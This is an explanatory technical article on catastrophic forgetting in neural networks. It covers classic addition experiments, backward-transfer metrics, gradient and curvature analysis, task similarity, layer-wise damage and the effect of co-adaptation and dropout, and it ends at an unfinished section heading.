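# Catastrophic interference in monolithic neural networks and how modular architectures are meant to reduce it

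## What happens when one network learns tasks in sequence

Catastrophic interference is a sharp loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on something new. A network that has mastered one task and then trains on another, without further practice on the first, often becomes good at the new task and nearly useless at the old one. Many researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Psychologists drew attention to it in 1989 and 1990 while testing neural networks as models of human memory. It is also an engineering problem because it may occur when someone adds a skill to a trained system without retraining it from the beginning. Researchers still measured it in a language model in 2025.

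People also forget, but this effect is called catastrophic because the loss was so fast and extensive. A few passes through new material could remove most of what a network had learned perfectly. The usual explanation is that the network stores all its knowledge in one set of adjustable numbers, so learning anything new changes numbers that the old knowledge depends on. Modular architectures are meant to limit those changes to part of the network.

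### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Layers of simple units transform that list, and the last layer produces another list that represents an answer. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Two networks with the same units and connections can do very different things if their weights differ.

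Training is a search for good weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and a way to reduce it. The standard way is the gradient step. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

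Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 multiplies its input by that weight, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If the correct output is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 9 and its slope with respect to the weight is −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 2 to 2.18, the output rises to 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05. Training a real network repeats this step many thousands of times, updating all the weights together. Backpropagation computes the slopes layer by layer, from the output backwards.

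Each training step adjusts the weights using only the examples in the current loss, so the order of training matters a great deal. A task here is a set of data and a goal that the network trains on for a period of time. In mixed training, examples from all tasks appear in random order, so the weights settle where the combined loss is low. In sequential training, the network finishes training on task A before it starts on task B, and from then on the loss includes only B. Training can then move the weights to any values that work for B, including values at which the network can no longer do A.

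How much learning a new task harms performance on earlier ones depends on how many answers each weight helps to produce. In a lookup table, every fact has its own entry, so rewriting one entry leaves the rest unchanged. An ordinary neural network instead represents an input as a pattern of activity across many units. Similar inputs produce overlapping patterns, and a single weight contributes to the answers for many inputs. This sharing allows what the network learns about one case to carry over to similar new cases, but it also means that nobody can identify the weights that hold one fact and protect only those.

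In a monolithic network, every input uses the same parameters (the weights and any other adjustable numbers), and every update may change them. A modular network has modules, which are groups of parameters that can be used or updated separately from the rest. A module might be a column of layers reserved for one task, or one of several parallel sub-networks from which the system picks a few for each input. The two kinds of network differ in degree, since most modular designs keep some parts that every task uses.

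Most current language models are transformers, and later sections refer to their parts by name. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its embeddings turn each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the list at each position separately and usually holds most of the layer's weights. An output layer then converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Developers train such a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues with a smaller set, such as questions with good answers or documents from one profession, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards high-scoring outputs. Pretraining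 mostly mixes its material, but the stages come one after another, so the whole process is sequential training.

### The addition experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the effect in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). "Connectionist" was the psychologists' word for models built from simple connected units. In their best-known demonstration, a network first learned the 17 "ones facts" (sums of single digits in which one number is 1) and then the 17 "twos facts".

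McCloskey and Cohen's network was small even for its time. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that it had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. Every sum went through all 2,600 connection weights. Twelve input units coded each of the two digits, and four more marked the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, and the next digit up shifted this group along by one. So the inputs for 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 shared all three units for the 4 and two of the three for the other digit. McCloskey and Cohen counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right answer than to the pattern for any other possible answer.

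The network learned the sums without trouble when they were all mixed in random order. In sequential training, McCloskey and Cohen switched to the twos after the network reached 100% accuracy on the ones facts. Accuracy on the ones fell to 57% after one pass through the new sums and to 30% after the second.

McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment compared their network with people. In a classic procedure from memory research, volunteers learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that pairs the same first words with different partners. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, people who had mastered the second list could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost almost the whole first list before it produced a single correct answer from the second. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, added practice on the first list and froze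 some of the weights, but none of these changes brought the network close to the human results.

Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the addition network and confirmed the basic finding. Each set had 16 problems, with none in both, and they averaged the results over five runs. One pass through the twos problems cut the number of ones problems the network got right from 16 to 8.6, and five passes cut it to 2.8. But they disputed the conclusion that networks of this type cannot learn as people do.

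Their first objection was that the network had not lost the old knowledge. After 40 passes through the ones and 40 through the twos, it got 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones again, together with the threes, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones rose to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. Over the first 25 passes, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, although a fresh network learned the two sets equally easily. Some trace of the ones must therefore have survived in the weights. A test score measures only current performance, and can badly understate what a little retraining would restore. Later researchers found that not all forgetting is so easily reversed, and many studies now measure the speed of relearning as well as accuracy.

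Hetherington and Seidenberg also objected to the training schedule, because schools keep assigning old problems on exercise sheets rather than dropping the ones for good before teaching the twos. They therefore trained a network in five stages, phasing in the twos, threes, fours and fives while phasing out the earlier sums. The last stage included no ones problems. After 35 more passes, or 2,730 trials on other problems, the network still answered 11.8 of 13 ones problems correctly (91%).

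This is strong evidence that strict separation of tasks caused much of the damage in the original experiment. It is weaker evidence that the network can learn tasks in sequence, because the improvement depended on repeating old problems during three of the four stages that introduced new ones. Someone who fine-tunes a language model may not have the data from its earlier training, or may have too much of it to repeat. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, so changing the network's size did not help, at least at this small scale.

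Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, interprets the addition experiment differently. He argues that McCloskey and Cohen chose the wrong network, one that memorised answers, and that a network able to learn the rule need not forget. To test this, he built a network that adds binary numbers as people do on paper, column by column with a carry. Each column has one of eight possible inputs (two digits and a carry, each 0 or 1) and needs two outputs, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The network therefore has 16 parameters to learn, which start at random values.

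The network trained for 2,000 steps on the ones facts and then for another 2,000 on the twos. The loss on both sets fell during the first stage, before the network had seen any of the twos, and kept falling during the second, so learning the twos made the network better at the ones. Two of the 16 parameters hardly moved because they cover a column with two 1s and a carried 1, which occurs in 3 + 3 but in none of the training sums. In a harder test, the network saw one random sum at a time, for 50 steps each. Its performance on unseen sums got worse at first, as it fitted each example at the expense of the rest. In most of 70 runs it had learned the rule by about step 1,000, though a few took nearly five times as long.

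The result shows that sequential training and shared weights do not by themselves produce forgetting. If one setting of the weights solves both tasks, and training on either task leads towards it, sharing weights helps. But Ruiz-Garcia could arrange this because he knew the rule for addition and built its outline into the network. No comparable outline exists for the mixture of facts, skills and habits that a language model learns, and arbitrary facts, such as the partners in a list of word pairs, have no common rule.

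### Stability and plasticity

The problem also appeared outside arithmetic. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested multilayer networks on a standard memory task, in which a person studies a series of items and later has to tell them from new ones. The networks learn to reproduce each item at the output, so a poor copy marks an item as unfamiliar. He found that they rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell old items from new ones also fell with further learning, or rose and fell irregularly, whereas in people it improves. This second failure is separate from the loss of old items, because a network that has learned to copy almost anything will reproduce a new item as faithfully as an old one, and a good copy is then no evidence that the network was trained on the item.

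These results reflect a conflict in any learning system between plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things, and stability, which means preserving what was learned before. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a 2013 paper, treats this as a general problem for memory, biological or artificial, and attributes the particular weakness of standard networks to their highly distributed, overlapping internal representations. If this explanation is right, anything that reduces the overlap should reduce the forgetting.

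Freezing a network's weights is an easy way to prevent forgetting, but it also prevents learning. A lookup table can take in new facts without disturbing old ones, but it cannot handle a case that is not in it. A network that gave each input its own private units would have the same defect. Overlap between the units used for different inputs causes interference, but it also lets a network generalise, so a remedy that removes the overlap also weakens generalisation. The practical question for every modular design is how much sharing it removes, and whether the tasks needed that sharing.

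### Measuring what a network loses

To compare remedies, researchers need a common measure of forgetting. The usual one is backward transfer, or BWT, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the network has learned the later ones. Let *R* with the subscripts *j* and *i* be the accuracy on task *i* just after the network has finished training on task *j*. For *T* tasks in all,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

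The formula takes the final accuracy on each task, subtracts the accuracy the network had when it had just learned that task, and averages the differences. The last task does not count, because nothing came after it. Suppose a network learns three tasks in turn:

| Task | Accuracy just after learning it | Accuracy at the end | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | −30 |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | −13 |
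| 3 | 91% | 91% | not counted |

The changes add up to −43, and dividing by two gives a BWT of −21.5 points. A negative BWT means forgetting, while a positive one means that learning later tasks improved performance on earlier tasks, as learning the twos did for the ones in Ruiz-Garcia's network. He reported losses, so there is no figure in points for that improvement. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's version of the addition experiment, the fall from 100% to 12.5% is a BWT of −87.5 points.

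Backward transfer (BWT) can look good even when a network learns badly. A network that stops learning after its first task has a BWT of zero, which indicates no forgetting, and so does one that never rises above chance on any task. BWT should therefore be reported with average final accuracy, which is about 75% in the three-task example. Because BWT is an average, it can also hide a large loss on a single task. A network that loses 40 points on one task and nothing on three others has a BWT of −10, the same as one that loses 10 points on each.

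A score also depends on what information the network receives at test time, especially the task label, which identifies the task an input belongs to. To illustrate the three possibilities, suppose a network learns to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on up to 8s from 9s.

- **Task label given.** The test supplies the image and the information that it comes from, say, the third pair. The network only has to choose between 4 and 5. Researchers call this task-incremental learning.
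- **Task label not needed.** The question is the same for every pair, for example whether the digit is even or odd. The network can answer without knowing which pair the image came from. This is domain-incremental learning.
- **Task label to be inferred.** The network sees an image and must say which of the ten digits it is. It has to work out the pair as well as the digit within the pair, although it never saw digits from different pairs together in training. This is class-incremental learning.

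The same method can succeed in one of the three settings and fail in another, so a BWT figure means little without the setting in which it was measured. The addition experiment belongs to the setting where the label is not needed, because a sum has the same answer whichever set it comes from. In the word-list experiment, the correct partner for a word depended on the list, and McCloskey and Cohen included a context pattern in the input to mark which list they wanted. This pattern served as a task label, but the network still forgot the first list. A label helps little unless something in the network keeps the weights for one task separate from those for another.

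Two kinds of methods try to reduce interference without such a separation. One, replay, mixes old training data into new training so that the loss still includes the earlier tasks. The phased schedule for the addition problems was an early example. When the old data are no longer available, some versions use the network itself to generate substitutes.

Weight penalties add a term to the loss that grows as weights move away from their old values. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones more heavily. With either replay or a weight penalty, the network can remain monolithic. An update for the new task may still reach every weight, so the network keeps its performance on old tasks only to the extent that the replayed examples or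 the penalty hold those weights in place.

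## How an update for one task damages another

A short calculation shows when an update for one task lowers or raises the loss on another, and why a network can forget a task even when it has ample capacity to retain it.

### Slope and curvature

Suppose a network has learned task A, and a training step on task B then changes its weights by Δ, a list with one small entry per weight. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a known point, gives the change in A's loss:

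$$L_A(w+\Delta)-L_A(w)\;\approx\; g_A\cdot\Delta\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H_A\,\Delta$$

The first term uses the gradient *g*, which lists the slope of A's loss with respect to each weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The second term uses the Hessian *H*, a square table of how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss bends along the direction of the step. A gradient step on B makes Δ equal to B's gradient times minus the learning rate *η*, so the change becomes

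$$-\,\eta\; g_A\cdot g_B\;+\;\tfrac{\eta^{2}}{2}\; g_B^{\top}H_A\,g_B$$

The first term depends on whether the two gradients agree. If they point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the step on B lowers A's loss too, as in Ruiz-Garcia's addition network. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the step raises A's loss. (Researchers have since compared gradient directions in the same way inside mixture-of-experts models.)

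Once the network has fully learned A, its weights sit at a minimum of A's loss, where every slope is zero. The first term is then zero whatever B's gradient is, which leaves only the curvature term. Because the loss cannot curve downwards at a minimum, a small step on B can only raise A's loss or leave it unchanged.

A model with two weights gives a simple numerical example. It computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A is a single example, the input (1, 1) with the target 2, which the model solves with the weights (1, 1). Task B is the input (1, 0) with the target 3. With these weights, the model outputs 1 on B, an error of −2. The gradient of this loss is the error times the input, so B's gradient is (−2, 0). A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.5 adds 1 to *w*₁ and leaves *w*₂ unchanged.

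| Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Loss on A | Output on B (target 3) | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), after learning A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1), after one step on B | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1), after learning B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

For task A, the curvature term is half the square of the total change in the two weights. The first step produces a total change of 1, which raises the loss by 0.5, and complete training produces a total change of 2, which raises it by 2. These figures match the table exactly because the loss in this model is quadratic. In a real network, the expansion is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the weights move further away.

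A smaller learning rate does not reduce the final damage to task A here. With a step of 0.25, the first update would raise A's loss by only 0.125, a quarter as much, but *w*₁ would still have to reach 3 and A's loss would still end at 2.

The slope term matters when the model has not yet learned A. If both weights start at 0, A's gradient is (−2, −2), B's is (−3, 0), and their dot product is 6. One step of size 0.5 on B then cuts A's loss from 2 to 0.125, so training on B helps A here, although the same training damages A after the model has learned it.

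### Room for both tasks

The last row of the table gives weights that solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output on A unchanged, and a change of (2, −2) leads from (1, 1) to the joint solution, (3, −1). But training on B never changes *w*₂, because that weight multiplies an input of 0 and so has a slope of zero. Mixed training would find the joint solution, since the examples from A would keep pushing both weights down while the output on A was too high.

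Larger models can run out of capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, but cannot reduce it below a limit set by the model's capacity. At that limit, even the best weights lose some performance on at least one task.

Freezing *w*₁ at 1 in the two-weight model prevents all forgetting of A, but it makes B unlearnable. Because *w*₂ has no effect on B's output, that output stays at 1 and the loss stays at 2. A weight penalty produces a compromise. Elastic weight consolidation rates the importance of each weight separately, and here both are equally important for A. With a penalty of half the squared movement of each weight, training on B stops at (2, 1), with a loss of 0.5 on each task. The penalty does not account for how lowering *w*₂ would offset the effect on A of raising *w*₁.

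A third weight offers another way out. Let *v* also multiply *x*₁, but only when a switch *s* is on:

$$y=(w_1+s\,v)\,x_1+w_2x_2$$

If we freeze the first two weights at (1, 1), start *v* at 0, and train it on B with the switch on, *v* rises to 2 and the model answers 1 + 2 = 3 on B. With the switch off, the model still answers 2 on A. The loss is zero on both tasks, and no update for B could have damaged A. This is about the smallest possible modular network, with *v* as the module for B.

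The protection works only if the switch is set correctly. If it is on by mistake for A, the output is 4 and the loss is 2, the same loss that ordinary training on B caused. If it is off by mistake for B, the loss is also 2. These errors are easier to undo than forgetting, because correcting the switch restores the right answer without retraining. In this example *x*₂ could control the switch, since it is 1 in task A and 0 in task B, but with real data the task is seldom so clear from the input.

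### Measuring the two terms in trained networks

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) measured slope and curvature in small image classifiers that learned one pair of classes, such as handwritten 0s and 1s, and then another. In three setups the networks learned the first pair well, with average accuracies of 97% to 99%. The gradient left over from the old task was only 2% to 7% as large as the new task's gradient, and curvature made up 65% to 90% of the estimated damage. A fourth network reached only 78% accuracy. When each pair of classes had its own outputs, this network's leftover gradient was 94% as large as the new one, and slope made up 57% of the estimated damage. The claim that forgetting starts with curvature therefore holds only for tasks that a network has learned thoroughly.

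The three well-trained setups forgot far less when each pair had separate outputs. They lost about 1 point of accuracy on average, compared with between 19 and 35 points when all pairs shared two outputs.

Curvature alone does not explain why forgetting is so severe, because a trained network's loss curves sharply in only a few directions, and a random step among hundreds of thousands of weights would mostly miss them. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* that nearly 10% of a new task's update lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Random steps of the same size did negligible harm to the old task. The curvature term tracked the early rise in the old task's loss, while the slope term captured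 little of it or even predicted an improvement.

Peng and colleagues' explanation is that training on the old task leaves weight matrices that transmit signals strongly in only a few directions. The old task's curvature and the new task's gradients both depend on these matrices, so both are confined to the same few directions. They derived this for deep networks without nonlinear functions and found that the effect needs at least two layers. The two-weight model has only one layer, and there B's update does no more damage than a random step of the same length would do on average. The example therefore shows how interference arises, but interference can be worse in a deep network.

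If curvature causes the damage, networks at flatter minima should forget less. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) made this argument for networks that learn a series of tasks. Watts, Li and colleagues tested it on language models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They write the damage as half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature along that direction. They trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, for a final stretch with a method that favours flat regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, this model lost 31% less of its general benchmark performance than one trained ordinarily. It also forgot less with two other fine-tuning datasets, but not with a fourth, which consisted of music.

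Watts and colleagues also checked the approximation in a smaller model. It usually predicted more damage than fine-tuning caused, and the gap widened with higher fine-tuning learning rates and longer pretraining. For a large model far from its starting point, the expansion gives only a rough upper limit on the damage.

### How similar the tasks are

In the two-weight model, training on B harmed A because B required a change, part of which fell on a weight that A used. Both conditions depend on how the tasks are related. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out this dependence exactly for linear models, which include the two-weight model. They assume that many settings of the weights solve each task and that at least one setting solves them all. Training on a task to convergence then moves the weights to the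 nearest setting that solves it.

With one example per task, the angle *θ* between the two inputs measures how similar the tasks are. The first task is safe, whatever the correct answers are, only if this angle is 0 or 90 degrees. Otherwise, after *n* rounds of training on A and then B, the loss on A can be as high as

$$(\cos^2\theta)^{2n-1}\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

on a scale where the untrained model's loss is at most 1. After a single round this is the product of two quantities, which pull in opposite directions. At small angles, solving A nearly solves B, so B requires only a small step. At large angles B may require a big step, but the step hardly touches anything A uses. The product peaks at 45 degrees, which is the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

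| Angle between the tasks | Worst loss on A after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 15° | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| 45° | 0.250 | below 0.001 |
| 75° | 0.063 | below 0.001 |
| 85° | 0.008 | below 0.001 |

Repetition changes which tasks cause the most forgetting. In the two-weight model, retraining on A moves the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 0), and a second turn on B moves them to (3, 0), where A's loss is 0.5 instead of 2. After a third turn on B, the loss is 0.125, and the weights are approaching (3, −1). When the tasks are nearly aligned, each round makes much less progress, so after ten rounds small angles between tasks cause the most forgetting. Evron and colleagues also constructed long sequences of tasks, each seen once, in which the average loss on earlier tasks gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the same tasks recur, in a cycle or at random, forgetting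 shrinks towards zero.

These results assume that some setting of the weights solves every task. Similar inputs protect an old task only when the answers are compatible. If task B were the input (1, 1) with the target 5, its angle to A would be 0, but learning it would raise A's loss to 4.5. The word lists in McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment had nearly this form, with the same first words paired with different partners.

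Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks. In this kind of experiment, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. Two teachers represent two tasks, and the experimenter can set exactly how similar they are. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to copy both. The student shared one set of first-layer weights between the tasks but had separate output weights for each.

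The student forgot most when the teachers' first-layer weights were moderately similar. With unrelated teachers, its performance on the first task held steady for a while before getting worse. With identical first-layer weights, its error on that task jumped at once but then settled at a fairly low level. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can assign a separate hidden unit to each of two unrelated teachers, and that correlated teachers are harder to separate. Similar teachers gave the student a faster start on the second task, but only students with nearly unrelated teachers eventually mastered it, while the others stopped improving.

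They then varied two kinds of similarity separately in wider networks. Tasks can share features, which the hidden units compute, or a readout, which extracts the answer from those features. Classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as small or large could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal. The temporary peak in forgetting was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical, whereas the lasting loss was lowest when both were identical. A single measure of task similarity therefore cannot predict how much a network will forget.

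Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same problem in networks trained to classify photographs. They first trained networks to distinguish two animals or two objects, and then a second pair. The networks forgot less about the first pair when the second was of the same kind. In another experiment, the networks first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then a new pair. This time they forgot most about the old classes that most resembled the new ones.

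Their explanation is that the relevant similarity lies in the network's features, which depend on what the network has had to learn. A network that has only distinguished ships from trucks has had no training that separates objects from animals, so pictures of animals activate many of the same features. The four-class network had learned to separate the two groups, and new objects hardly disturbed its animal classes. To make this precise, Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a model in which the features stay fixed and only the last layer learns. One step on the new task changes the output *f* for an old input *x* by

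$$\Delta f(x)=-\,\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum runs over the new examples *x'* and Θ is the overlap between the features of the two inputs. The last factor is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on the new example, which is zero if the answer is already right. In the two-weight model the features are simply the inputs. Their overlap is 1, the slope is −2 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the output on A rises by 1, from 2 to 3, as in the table of weights. No overlap means no damage, and neither does a new task that the network can already do.

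Two further experiments supported this account. In one, the first task had an extra category of miscellaneous images, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. In the other, the second task used blends of old and new images, and forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

Not every experiment finds that forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports that forgetting rose steadily as a later task shared fewer classes with the first. The results may be compatible, since the network may represent the new classes with features it also uses for the old ones.

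### Which layers do the forgetting

Ramasesh and colleagues also looked for the damage layer by layer. They used three standard image-recognition networks, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and split the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photographs into two tasks of five, with a separate output layer for each. They compared each layer's activity before and after the second task, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. Activity changed a great deal in the layers near the output but hardly at all in those near the input. The same happened in a second setup with a single output layer, where the categories stayed the same but their contents changed (from dolphins to whales, for example).

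A change in activity does not necessarily cause forgetting, so they also intervened on the weights. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected accuracy on that task, so learning it required little change to those layers. After the second task, they reset blocks of layers to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the highest layers, excluding the output layer, restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task. Resetting the same number of the lowest layers restored far less. The reset test is the stronger evidence because it shows directly which weight changes caused the forgetting.

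The damaged networks still held much of the information about the first task. Their accuracy on it had fallen from 87% to 48% in DenseNet, from 77% to 59% in ResNet and from 80% to 59% in VGG. But linear classifiers trained on their internal activity reached 80%, 76% and 79% respectively, compared with 42% to 54% for classifiers trained on the activity of untrained networks. This suggests that much of the loss came from later layers no longer using that information correctly.

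Several of their other tests are relevant to modular design. Giving each task its own copy of the network's last two stages recovered much of the lost accuracy, so a network may not need a separate copy of every stage for each task. Training only the new output layer for up to five passes before unfreezing the rest of the network also reduced forgetting. Widening the networks, over a roughly tenfold range of parameters, made almost no difference, which agrees with Hetherington and Seidenberg's result for much smaller networks. When replay and elastic weight consolidation worked, they mainly kept the higher layers stable. Such stability is sufficient to prevent forgetting but not necessary, because in an artificial case where the two tasks' features did not overlap, the last layer changed greatly and the network forgot nothing.

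These were small image classifiers. In language models, where the damage occurs depends on the new data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze one group of parameters at a time while training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text. A language model's output layer has a row of weights for each token, and many English tokens rarely occur in Korean. In five of six settings, freezing the output-layer parameters with the smallest typical gradients, which belong mostly to these rare tokens, reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without reducing what the model learned. Freezing parameters with similarly small gradients in the layers between input and output reduced forgetting by almost nothing. In the sixth setting, the smallest model forgot so much at its usual learning rate that freezing did not help, but freezing did help at a lower rate.

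At each position, the model assigns some probability to every token, and the gradient step lowers the probability of all those that did not occur. A token that never appears in the new text is therefore pushed down slightly every time and never pushed back up. Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, divides each update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so even tiny gradients produce full-sized steps if they are consistent.

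When Han and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on English instructions, whose vocabulary was familiar, less of the forgetting came from changes to the output layer. Freezing that layer prevented at most 12% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% to 45%. But freezing the feed-forward layers also reduced how much the models learned by 4% to 15%, because these layers were storing the new material too.

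## How the parts of a network come to depend on one another

After learning a second task, the image networks that Ramasesh and colleagues studied did badly on the first, although their layers still held most of the information needed for it. This can happen because the layers of a network learn together, and each one learns to use the particular patterns of activity that the layers below it produce. If training on a new task changes those patterns, a later layer can give wrong answers even though its own weights have not changed.

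### Co-adaptation and dropout

Co-adaptation means that parts of a network adjust to one another during training, so that each works only alongside the others. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, used the term for hidden units that are useful only alongside several specific other units, for example because those units correct their mistakes. They were concerned with overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. When there is little training data, many settings of the weights fit the examples almost perfectly, but with most of these settings the units work well together only on those examples.

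Dropout, a remedy for this dependence, switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half every time the network processes a training example. Because any other hidden unit may be off, each unit has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. At test time all the units are active, and their outgoing weights are halved to compensate. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when it also removed a fifth of the input pixels.

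In one network trained with dropout, the first-layer features looked like simple pen strokes, whereas ordinary training produced features that were hard to interpret. Hinton and colleagues took this as confirmation that dropout reduces co-adaptation, but looking at features does not test whether units depend on one another. They also compared co-adapted units to genes that work only in combination, so that a small change in the environment can greatly reduce fitness. Training on a second task changes each unit's environment by changing the units around it, which is a reason to expect co-adapted networks to forget more, but the 2012 experiments did not measure forgetting.

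In *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization*, Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) describe how ordinary training makes a network's feature layers and final classifier depend on each other. Each step fits the classifier more closely to the current features and the features to the current classifier, however convoluted the features or the classifier's boundaries are. To break this cycle, they trained the features against a long series of weak classifiers, each fitted from scratch to a small batch of images, so that the features could not adapt to any one of them. A final classifier could then reach high accuracy after training on a single image per class.

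### Cutting a trained network in two

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested for co-adaptation directly. They trained an eight-layer network on 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the network classified 62.5% of new images correctly. They then froze the first few layers, reset the rest to random values and retrained those on the same images. Since the task was the same, the frozen features were good enough for it. Any drop in accuracy had to occur because retraining did not find upper-layer weights that worked with those features as well as the old ones had.

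Cutting the network after the first or second layer did not reduce accuracy. Cutting it after any of layers 3 to 6 did, most of all after layers 4 and 5. Accuracy was nearly normal with a cut after layer 6, presumably because one or two layers are easy to relearn. The drop disappeared when the lower layers could also change during retraining. Gradient descent had found a good solution the first time only because it trained the layers jointly, which Yosinski and colleagues call fragile co-adaptation. Sato and colleagues point out that this occurred even though the original training used dropout, and they cite a 2018 critique in which Helmbold and Long argued that dropout does not necessarily prevent co-adaptation.

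In a second experiment, the upper layers learned the other 500 classes on top of frozen layers trained on the first 500. Most of the drop in performance came from broken co-adaptation when the network was cut after layers 3 to 5, and from features too specific to the old classes when it was cut after layers 6 and 7. Reusing a frozen part of a network as a module may therefore reduce performance both because its features suit another task and because the new layers cannot restore the original co-adaptation.

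These experiments show by intervention that the middle layers depended on one another, but not that this dependence causes forgetting, because none of them tested a network on its first task after it had learned a second.

### Dropout as a test of forgetting

Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) measured forgetting in an early study, *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers on an old task and then on a new one, with and without dropout. In one pair of tasks, both were digit recognition, but the pixels were in a different order in each. In another, the networks judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, with a different kind of product in each task. The last pair consisted of one review task and one digit task. For each pair, they tried four types of hidden unit and 25 random choices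 of network size and training settings.

For all three pairs of tasks, dropout gave the best results on the old task and on the new one, and the best compromises between them. This is consistent with the idea that co-adaptation contributes to forgetting and dropout reduces it. But dropout also works best in larger networks. In one search for a good digit classifier, the best network with dropout had 56% more parameters than the best without it, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought the extra capacity might explain much of the benefit. It cannot explain all of it, because on the dissimilar pair, reviews and digits, dropout improved performance even though it made the best network smaller for most types of unit, and they had no explanation for the remaining benefit.

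The researchers also found that the first-layer weights looked much the same before and after the pixels were reordered, which suggests that the higher layers had changed to accommodate the scrambled input. It would have been simpler for the first layer to translate the new pixel order into the old pen strokes, leaving the rest of the network intact.

A direct test would vary co-adaptation alone, confirm the difference by cutting and retraining the networks, and then measure how much each one forgets. No one seems to have run this experiment yet, so co-adaptation remains a plausible but undemonstrated cause of forgetting. Later work has tested the narrower idea that a network forgets when its features change and the computations that use them do not change to match.

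### A model of features and readouts

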